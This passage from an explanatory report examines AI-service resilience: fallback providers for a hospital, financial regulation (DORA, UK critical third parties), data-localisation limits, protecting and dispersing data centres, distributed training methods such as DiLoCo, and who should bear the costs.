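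Ordinary outages also provide practice, so a company that switches automatically would probably use its fallback many times before it lost a region. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days on which user reports about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had 51 such days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude, whose audience was growing, accounted for 39 of the 51.

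### A hospital adds two fallbacks

Suppose a hospital uses AI to summarise patients' records for emergency doctors and to draft letters. At its busiest it sends 1,000 requests an hour, 150 of them from the emergency department. It begins with one provider in one region.

OpenAI reports 99.64 per cent availability for ChatGPT, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. At that rate a service is down for about 32 hours a year, which the example assumes for each provider. The other figures are invented. The hospital's internet connection fails for 6 hours a year, and its own power or network fails for 2.

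The hospital then adds a second provider in a distant region. If the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 7 minutes a year. But with 20 failures a year, and 6 minutes to notice each one and redirect requests, switching adds 2 hours of downtime a year. Finally, the hospital installs an open-weight model in its own building.

| Cause | Hours without AI: one provider | Second provider added | Local model added |
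|---|---|---|---|
| Fault at a provider or in its region | 32 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Switching between providers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Internet connection | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The hospital's own power or network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | About 10 | About 4 |

The second provider removes most of the ordinary downtime, and switching to it faster would help more than adding a third. The second provider also protects the hospital if a strike destroys the first region. If the second provider has enough capacity, the hospital could be working again in minutes, whereas with only one provider it might wait days for capacity in another region or months for the destroyed one to be rebuilt.

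In an ordinary year, the local model is mainly useful for covering the 6 hours without internet. It can handle only 200 requests an hour, which is enough for the emergency department and a few letters. The hospital must first test the model on the hospital's own cases, because a summary that leaves out an allergy could be worse than no summary. If the second provider is working but accepts only some of the hospital's requests, the hospital should send the emergency department's requests to that provider's better model and the letters to the local one.

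None of this helps if malware shuts down the hospital's own network, because staff could not reach any of the three models. They would have to read the records themselves, perhaps from printed copies, and they need to practise that too.

The calculation also assumes that the two providers fail separately. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that even if the overlapping outages of 3 September 2026 were a coincidence, separate failures at the same time can cause a customer much the same trouble as a shared one. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, complained that customers can't judge the risk of a repeat when providers don't explain the causes. The hospital could ask both providers which data centres they use, but it may not get an answer.

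### Rules that require a plan

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must record where their IT equipment is, set recovery objectives, and assess whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. They must also have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function, and test their continuity plans at least once a year.

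DORA requires companies to test their backups periodically and to restore data on systems separate from the originals, according to Advisera's *Article 12*. The strictest rules apply to companies whose failure would stop a whole market. A central counterparty, which stands between buyers and sellers so that neither loses if the other defaults, must plan to recover its critical functions within two hours, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Components of the ICT business continuity policy*. A central securities depository, which records who owns shares and bonds, must have a second site far enough away that one event is unlikely to hit both.

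DORA also lets supervisors oversee the suppliers directly. They used financial companies' registers of contracts to identify the most important suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the first list had 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Supervisors could also use the registers to find a dependency that no single bank can see, such as 40 banks whose fallbacks all use the same cloud.

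Britain has a similar system for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial companies at once. Its regulators have overseen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, and these companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can collect information and make and enforce rules for these suppliers, but only for services that matter to the financial system as a whole, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

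Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more companies to its list of critical third parties in November. One of them, the payments company Form3, runs its service on several clouds at once, which shows that a multi-provider design is practical for a payment system. But payments follow fixed rules and give the same result on any cloud, while two AI models may answer the same question differently.

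None of the nine designated third parties is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The case for designating AI providers will grow as banks use AI for more of their work, because a bank's plan for losing a cloud region may not cover losing a model.

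Neither system moves responsibility from the customer to the supplier. A British bank must still make its own contingency plans, no matter how closely regulators supervise Amazon. Neither system covers hospitals. In the EU, NIS2 covers most larger hospitals and requires backups and recovery plans, but in much less detail.

### When data may not leave the country

Data-localisation laws, which require organisations to keep certain data inside the country, may make a distant backup illegal. These laws vary in how much they forbid. Indian companies may keep their accounts on foreign servers if a server in India has a daily backup, so they can hold copies in several countries. But India's central bank requires companies to store data on domestic payments only in India, where a war or an earthquake could destroy every legal copy.

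Governments adopt such rules to protect citizens' privacy, give their own courts access to the data and keep foreign courts from demanding it. But Cruzes distinguishes legal control from the practical ability to run a system. After a strike, a country could have full legal control of its hospital records but no working machines to read them.

The problem is worst in a small country where the chosen provider has only one region. UAE law generally forbids storing or processing health data abroad, though ministers have allowed exceptions. A hospital without an exception could not legally follow AWS's March 2026 advice to move to another region.

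A few governments have found ways round this by keeping copies of their data abroad. In February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that public bodies could keep data in foreign clouds, and copies of important state registers soon left the country. Estonia keeps copies of essential databases at a data centre in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the site protection much like an embassy's. Both countries acted before they needed the copies. A government that waits for the first strike may be unable to reach the data it has just agreed to move, as happened to some of Amazon's customers.

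AI makes localisation easier in one way, because a general-purpose model normally contains no hospital records and a hospital can download an open-weight one from abroad. Sending requests abroad is harder, because a model must receive a patient's history to summarise it. The hospital could remove names first, but a rare illness and a date of admission may still identify someone. EU data-protection law lets personal data move between member states, so a hospital in Poland could usually use a backup in Spain. Where the law forbids all processing abroad, a local model may be the only fallback if the country's cloud regions fail.

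### What if everyone switches at once?

A backup AI provider that could take on one hospital's work may not have room for a thousand hospitals at once. Suppose three providers do 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a country's AI work, and each uses 85 per cent of its capacity. If the largest fails, the other two together have room for only about a quarter of its work. Most of its customers' contingency plans would then fail at the same time, even if each plan was sensible on its own.

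Automatic switching can make the shortage worse. Pandey and Singh sent 100 conversations at once to a fallback provider that accepted only 15 requests a minute. Their software retried each rejected request every two seconds, sending up to 3,000 requests a minute, and eventually crashed. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each rejection (about 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on) and add a small random delay so that the requests don't all arrive together. This prevents the crash but doesn't raise the limit, so answering 100 users once each still takes almost 7 minutes.

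The objection applies most to customers who rely on finding spare capacity when a region is lost. A hospital that has paid to reserve capacity with its second provider should still get it. Providers can't offer reservations to everybody unless they buy extra accelerators, but what customers will pay for a reservation shows how much they value a fallback.

Postponing less urgent work would help more people for less money. In the example, the two surviving providers can together do about 70 per cent of the country's AI work. If all customers, including those the two already serve, postponed the least urgent 30 per cent, the rest could continue. But the surviving providers have no obvious reason to delay their own customers' marketing emails so that a rival's customer can summarise medical records. Telephone networks have faced the same problem. In the United States, authorised emergency staff,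 including some at hospitals, can get priority for their calls when the lines are full. AI computing seems to have no equivalent.

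## Can data centres be protected or spread out?

Operators can protect data centres fairly well against sabotage and partly against drones, but no affordable measure reliably protects a large site against a determined army. They can also spread computing capacity over several sites, so that one attack destroys less of it. Inference is easy to spread, but training is harder, and nobody has publicly shown that training across sites works for the largest models.

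| Measure | Threat it meets | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger buildings | Sabotage, fire and smaller drones | Moderate | Heavy missiles |
| Underground building | Most drones and many missiles | High, and slow to build | Loss of power, water or fibre from outside |
| Air defence | Drones and some missiles | High, and continues for years | Large attacks and shortages of interceptors |
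| Siting away from conflict | Wars within range | Less local control, and sometimes slower answers | Sabotage and unexpected wars |
| Undisclosed locations | Criminals and activists | Low | Governments with satellites and spies |
| Spare equipment | Long waits for repairs | Low for transformers, high for chips | The attack itself |
| Many smaller sites | Loss of any one site | Less efficient building, and more sites to guard | Attacks on several sites, and faults in shared software |

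### Stronger buildings and underground sites

The Straits Times reports that the UAE's redesign of its planned 5-gigawatt campus will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Fire walls between computer halls can also keep a fire in one hall from destroying the whole building. Ukraine has built concrete shelters around many of its large transformers, and the shelters have withstood drones better than missiles.

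Whether stronger construction is worthwhile depends mostly on the location. In an invented example, a campus has $10 billion of buildings and $20 billion of chips, and strengthening it costs $1 billion and halves the damage from any attack. If the chance of losing the campus is one in 200 a year, as it might be near a war, the average loss is $150 million a year. Strengthening saves half of that, or about $1.1 billion over 15 years, so the owner roughly breaks even. If the chance is one in 10,000, as it might be in Ohio, strengthening saves only about $22 million over 15 years, and the owner could reasonably leave it out.

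Building underground protects against more weapons. Companies already run data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, and the UAE is considering mountain sites for its most sensitive data, such as the military's. But excavation is slow and expensive, and an underground site needs as much power and has to remove as much heat as one on the surface. Kitson (2026), in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*, reports that Mehdi Paryavi, founder of the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, recommends considering bunkers but concedes that they may slow the growth of AI.

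Burying the data is much cheaper than burying the chips. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a few ordinary disks, so a company could keep its models and its customers' most important records in a small underground vault. An attack on the data centre would still stop the service, but the company could restart it wherever it could find enough chips.

### What it costs to shoot down a drone

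The investor Stein (2026) writes in *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* that attack drones often cost less than $50,000. Firing one missile from the American Patriot air defence system at such a drone costs about $4 million, at least 80 times the drone's price.

The defender should also compare the missile's price with the damage it prevents. If a drone would destroy $100 million of accelerators, shooting it down with a $4 million missile is good value. Supply is a more serious problem, because the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the latest Patriot missiles in 2025, and many countries want them. An attacker with enough cheap drones could use up the defender's stock of missiles.

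Ukraine has reduced the cost imbalance with guns, jamming and small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. A defender who needs three $5,000 interceptors to stop a $50,000 drone spends less than the attacker. But these interceptors are too slow to catch most missiles, so a site that faces both drones and missiles also needs expensive defences.

Even a good air defence will let some drones through. If it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of 20 drones, independently, two get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is only 12 per cent. If the chance for each drone is 99 per cent, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82 per cent. Air defence therefore works best when the building it protects can withstand an occasional hit.

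Paryavi suggests protecting data centres with systems like Israel's Iron Dome. One battery costs roughly $100 million, or about 0.3 per cent of the price of a $30 billion campus, before crew wages and replacement interceptors. But private owners are generally not allowed to shoot down aircraft, so governments have to run most air defences, and a battery that guards a data centre may leave a power station or a city without one. The UAE plans to include drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment in its redesigned project.

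### Distance and secrecy

A data centre in a peaceful region far from any likely enemy needs much less of this protection. Moving a text chatbot's servers to another continent adds only a fraction of a second to each answer. The main drawbacks are political. A government may want AI computing under its own control, and local laws may forbid sending some data abroad.

It is also hard to predict which places will stay peaceful for the life of a data centre. Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens, and Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the war an "economic earthquake" for them. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that nobody can move a data centre when a threat appears, whereas the United States could move its B-1 bombers out of Britain in October 2026. The Council expects the Gulf to remain a risky place for data centres after the war ends.

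Long-range drones have also increased the safe distance from an attacker. Stein notes that Ukrainian drones struck a petrochemical complex about 800 miles from Ukraine in August 2026. Distance offers less protection if an attacker can smuggle small drones into the target country, as Ukraine did in 2025 to strike Russian air bases.

Secrecy costs little but seldom protects a large site for long. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show where Stargate UAE was being built. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters. The site's risk was increased by its proximity to an air base that hosts American troops and had come under attack.

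An operator has a better chance of hiding a few racks of backup machines in an ordinary building. That could protect them from criminals and activists, but local firefighters may also know less about the site.

### Spare transformers and chips

Spare equipment can greatly shorten the recovery from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. Suppose an attack destroys two of a campus's ten main transformers, leaving a fifth of its chips without power, and new transformers take two years to arrive. If the campus has $20 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years, the idle fifth loses $800 million a year, or $1.6 billion by the time the transformers arrive. At an invented price of $10 million each, two spares would cost $20 million. They would be worth buying if the chance of needing them during the campus's life were more than about one in 80.

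The spares have to be stored where the same attack won't destroy them, and they have to fit the equipment they connect to. Companies could share a reserve more easily if they agreed on a few standard designs. American electricity companies have had a sharing scheme since 2006. Each member must keep a certain number of spare transformers. If terrorists destroy a member's substations and the president declares an emergency, the other members must sell it their spares. Data-centre owners could set up a similar scheme.

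Stockpiling spare accelerators makes much less sense. Keeping a tenth of the campus's chips in reserve would tie up $2 billion, and the idle chips would lose about $400 million in value each year. It is better to run the extra chips at another site until an emergency.

A reserve of spare chips is more useful to a company that may be unable to buy replacements at any price. Yandex's three supercomputers use NVIDIA's A100, a chip introduced in 2020 that the company cannot easily replace because of American export controls. A few hundred spares might be more useful to Yandex than to a hyperscaler that receives new deliveries every week.

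### Spreading inference

Any site with a copy of the model can serve users, and a single rack of 72 modern GPUs can hold a trillion-parameter model. An operator could therefore run the same chatbot from dozens of places.

Very small sites waste some capacity because demand at each one is less steady. If requests arrive at random, a site that normally handles 10,000 at a time will typically see swings of about 100, or 1 per cent. A site that handles 100 will see swings of about 10, or 10 per cent, so it needs proportionally more spare machines. The operator can avoid most of this waste by sending extra requests to other sites, but the software that directs them must not become a single point of failure.

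The supply of chips limits how far inference can be spread out, because the surviving sites need spare capacity to take over a lost site's work. That capacity may be hard to find, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

### Training in several places

Training is harder to spread because groups of chips normally have to average their changes to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, each group has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a 1-terabit-per-second link, sending that takes 16 seconds, and receiving the averaged result takes another 16. If the computing for one step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend about three-quarters of their time waiting.

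If the sites exchange changes only once every 100 steps, the average transfer time falls from 16 seconds to 0.16 seconds a step in each direction, and the chips wait only about 3 per cent of the time.

Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. It repeats these steps:

1. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for a set number of steps on different data.
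2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved.
3. A coordinator averages the movements, updates the shared model and sends it back.

For example, if a parameter starts at 5.0 and two sites move it to 4.6 and 4.8, the average movement is −0.3, so simple averaging would set it to 4.7. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous movements and usually gives a better model.

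Later versions reduced the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in pieces while training continues, so that the link is never overloaded. But the sites still have to keep pace, and one slow or broken site can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version without this restriction. A coordinator combines whatever updates have arrived and lets a failed group of chips catch up once it is working again.

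Douillard and colleagues tested this on a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They divided the chips into eight groups and simulated the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed about once a year, so a chip failed somewhere in the cluster every 26 seconds. With the new method, 88 per cent of computing time was useful, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can also continue on fewer chips. The new method also used roughly a hundredth of the network capacity. The resulting model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for ordinary training.

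In the simulation, failed chips eventually came back, so the test doesn't show what happens after the permanent loss of a site. Seven of the eight groups could in principle carry on, but more slowly. The coordinator could become a single point of failure, but it runs on ordinary processors, so a standby in another region would be fairly cheap.

The same method can use chips that are free for only part of the day. In another test, Douillard and colleagues temporarily increased the number of groups from 4 to 16, as an operator might at night when fewer people use its chatbots. This cut the training time by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for ordinary training. Sites built mainly for inference could therefore also contribute to training.

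### Does spreading training make models worse?

Exchanging less often can make the model slightly worse, because the copies diverge between exchanges and their changes then combine less well. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this as the main drawback, although it cites research in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same amount of computing.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) found little loss of quality in a small language model, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With two machines, perplexity was 34.13 for ordinary training, 35.35 for DiLoCo when the machines exchanged changes every 128 steps, and 36.37 when they did so every 512. With four machines and an exchange every 128 steps, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training (33.33 against 34.12).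 Exchanging changes every 128 steps reduced the data sent by two machines from about 200,000 gigabytes to 94.

Sites can also send less precise numbers. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training at four sites joined by long-distance fibre. In a very small test model, sending each parameter's change in 5 bits worked almost as well as using the usual 16. With 5 bits, one colour of light in a 1,000 km fibre could carry 158 billion changes a second instead of 52 billion, so a trillion-parameter update would take about 6 seconds instead of 19. One fibre can carry dozens of colours at once.

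Companies normally build such links to work 99.999 per cent of the time, but training seems to need much less reliability. Reddy estimated that the test model, which had only 22,000 parameters, could miss 2 per cent of the exchanges with little effect. When sites missed between a fifth and a quarter of the exchanges, the model's error rose by about 7 per cent if the interruptions were short and 16 per cent if they were long. Reddy did not measure how much precision a language model needs late in training.

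The largest public distributed training runs are still far smaller than those for frontier models. In 2025 the start-up Nous Research began training a 40-billion-parameter model over the internet. Covenant-72B, which a group of volunteers finished in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Douillard and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²².

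Large companies may already do much more in private. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with dedicated fibre so they could train models together. This connection can protect a training run against the loss of one site only if the other has the latest checkpoint and can continue alone.

### Do the best models need giant campuses?

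In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about 200 times as large as Covenant-72B's, but it doesn't require a giant campus.

An H100 GPU performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second in large training runs, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. They would draw around 45 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The same run would take less than a week on all of the roughly 470,000 H100-equivalents that New Carlisle had at the end of 2025.

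A developer that lost its largest campus could therefore train another model of this kind at a much smaller site, if it still had its data, software and staff. An attacker would also find such a run harder to stop, because many more sites could host it. This weakens the argument that only a few enormous campuses can produce leading models.

However, Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, and the exceptions may include the most capable ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that one planned for 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. The larger figure would take around 430,000 H100s running for 100 days, nearly as many as New Carlisle had at the end of 2025. These are guesses from outside the company, and Kaplan says public estimates have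 typically been too high.

Training the released models is also only a small part of what Anthropic does with its machines. At $3 an hour for each H100, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The rest pays for other work, including inference, experiments and training runs that never become products.

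Kaplan credits better methods for much of the recent progress, but researchers need compute to find them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a physical attack halved a company's research compute and left its labour unchanged, progress would slow by about 27 per cent (1 − 0.5^0.45). The drop would be larger if AI systems did part of the research. The exponents are rough assumptions, but they suggest that a company could lose much of its compute and still improve its models.

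Experiments are easier to spread out than one large training run, since researchers can test different ideas at different sites. Much of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is also easier to spread out. Many sites can generate the attempts separately and need only occasional copies of the updated model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with machines around the world.

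Reinforcement learning, which follows the first stage of training, can improve a model a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If reinforcement learning continues to make up a growing share of training, developers will have less need for single giant campuses.

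### The case for staying concentrated

One large campus is usually cheaper to build and run than ten small ones, because the owner negotiates one power contract, designs one set of buildings and keeps one team of specialists. Researchers can also use all the chips for one urgent run without rewriting their software. But ten smaller sites could sometimes open sooner, because more places on the grid can supply 100 megawatts than 1,000.

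Concentration also makes physical protection cheaper. An air-defence battery that guards one campus might cost $100 million, whereas protecting ten distant sites equally well would cost $1 billion. Paryavi wants Europe to concentrate its data centres in a few heavily secured zones for this reason, and because workers and energy are scarce. But an attack that gets through can destroy much more.

The risk of model theft is the strongest security argument for having few sites. In DiLoCo every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so training at eight sites gives a thief eight places to try. If each site has a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a successful theft, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year is almost 4 per cent. A thief may also improve these odds by choosing the site with the weakest security. Inference has the same problem, because every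 site that runs a model needs all the model's parameters.

Encryption reduces the risk of model theft. Some newer accelerators can keep a model encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, though security researchers have found flaws in such systems. A developer can also keep its most dangerous unreleased model at two or three well-guarded sites and run older or smaller models at many more. The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so its users can run it at as many sites as they like.

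Governments monitoring AI development would also find a few large campuses easier to inspect than hundreds of small sites. If developers spread out their training to survive attacks, they would unintentionally make inspections harder. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worries that Kaplan's figure undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that whether it does depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require.

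For most companies, a sensible compromise is to spread inference over several regions and keep each large training run at one or two sites, with recent checkpoints stored elsewhere. Users then keep their service after an attack, and the developer loses time but not the model. This compromise is less suitable for a country at war, where even a few months without training could matter.

### Who should pay?

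Stein argues that companies should include the cost of possible attacks when they compare one large site with several smaller ones. In an invented example, a company can build one campus for $30 billion or ten smaller sites for $33 billion. Each year there is a one in 200 chance of an attack that destroys one site. Losing the campus costs customers another $20 billion, while losing one of the ten sites costs them $2 billion.

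| | One campus | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | $30 billion | $33 billion |
| Owner's average loss over 15 years | $2.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Customers' average loss over 15 years | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Total | $33.75 billion | $33.4 billion |

The ten sites cost slightly less than the single campus when customers' losses are included. But the company would pay $3 billion more to build them and save only $2 billion, so it will choose the campus unless someone changes its incentives. The result also assumes that an attacker strikes only once. If every site has its own one in 200 chance of a fire or an attack, building ten does not reduce the owner's average loss, although customers are still less likely to lose everything at once.

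A subsidy of about $1 billion would make the company willing to build the ten sites. But governments rarely know a company's true costs, so they may pay for something it would have done anyway. Taxpayers would also be paying to protect the property of some of the world's richest companies. Subsidies are easier to justify for a shared stock of transformers, or for spare capacity that hospitals could use in an emergency.

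Regulation would put the cost on owners, who would pass some of it on to their customers. A rule could require companies to keep essential services running after the loss of any one site, and let each company choose how. That would avoid requiring thick concrete at sites that don't need it. But large companies can meet such rules more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could increase concentration. A country that regulates alone may also lose investment to its neighbours.

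Insurers can encourage safer choices without a regulator having to decide what they are, by charging more for a large campus near a war than for a small one far away. But private insurers may withdraw when the danger rises, and a single war could lead to claims from every data centre in a region. Britain faced a similar problem with terrorism in the early 1990s and set up Pool Re, a fund that insurers pay into and the government supports if the money runs out. A similar fund for data centres could charge less to owners who spread their sites or keep spares, but the government guarantee would leave taxpayers with the largest losses.

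Owners should pay for most of the protection that mainly benefits their own sites, including guards, strong buildings and spare transformers. The operators of Britain's civil nuclear sites already pay most of the cost of the special armed police force that guards them. Governments should pay for air defences that also protect the surrounding area. If a government wants a large AI campus in a dangerous place for reasons of national prestige or control, it should pay more of the extra cost, because the company could have built somewhere safer.
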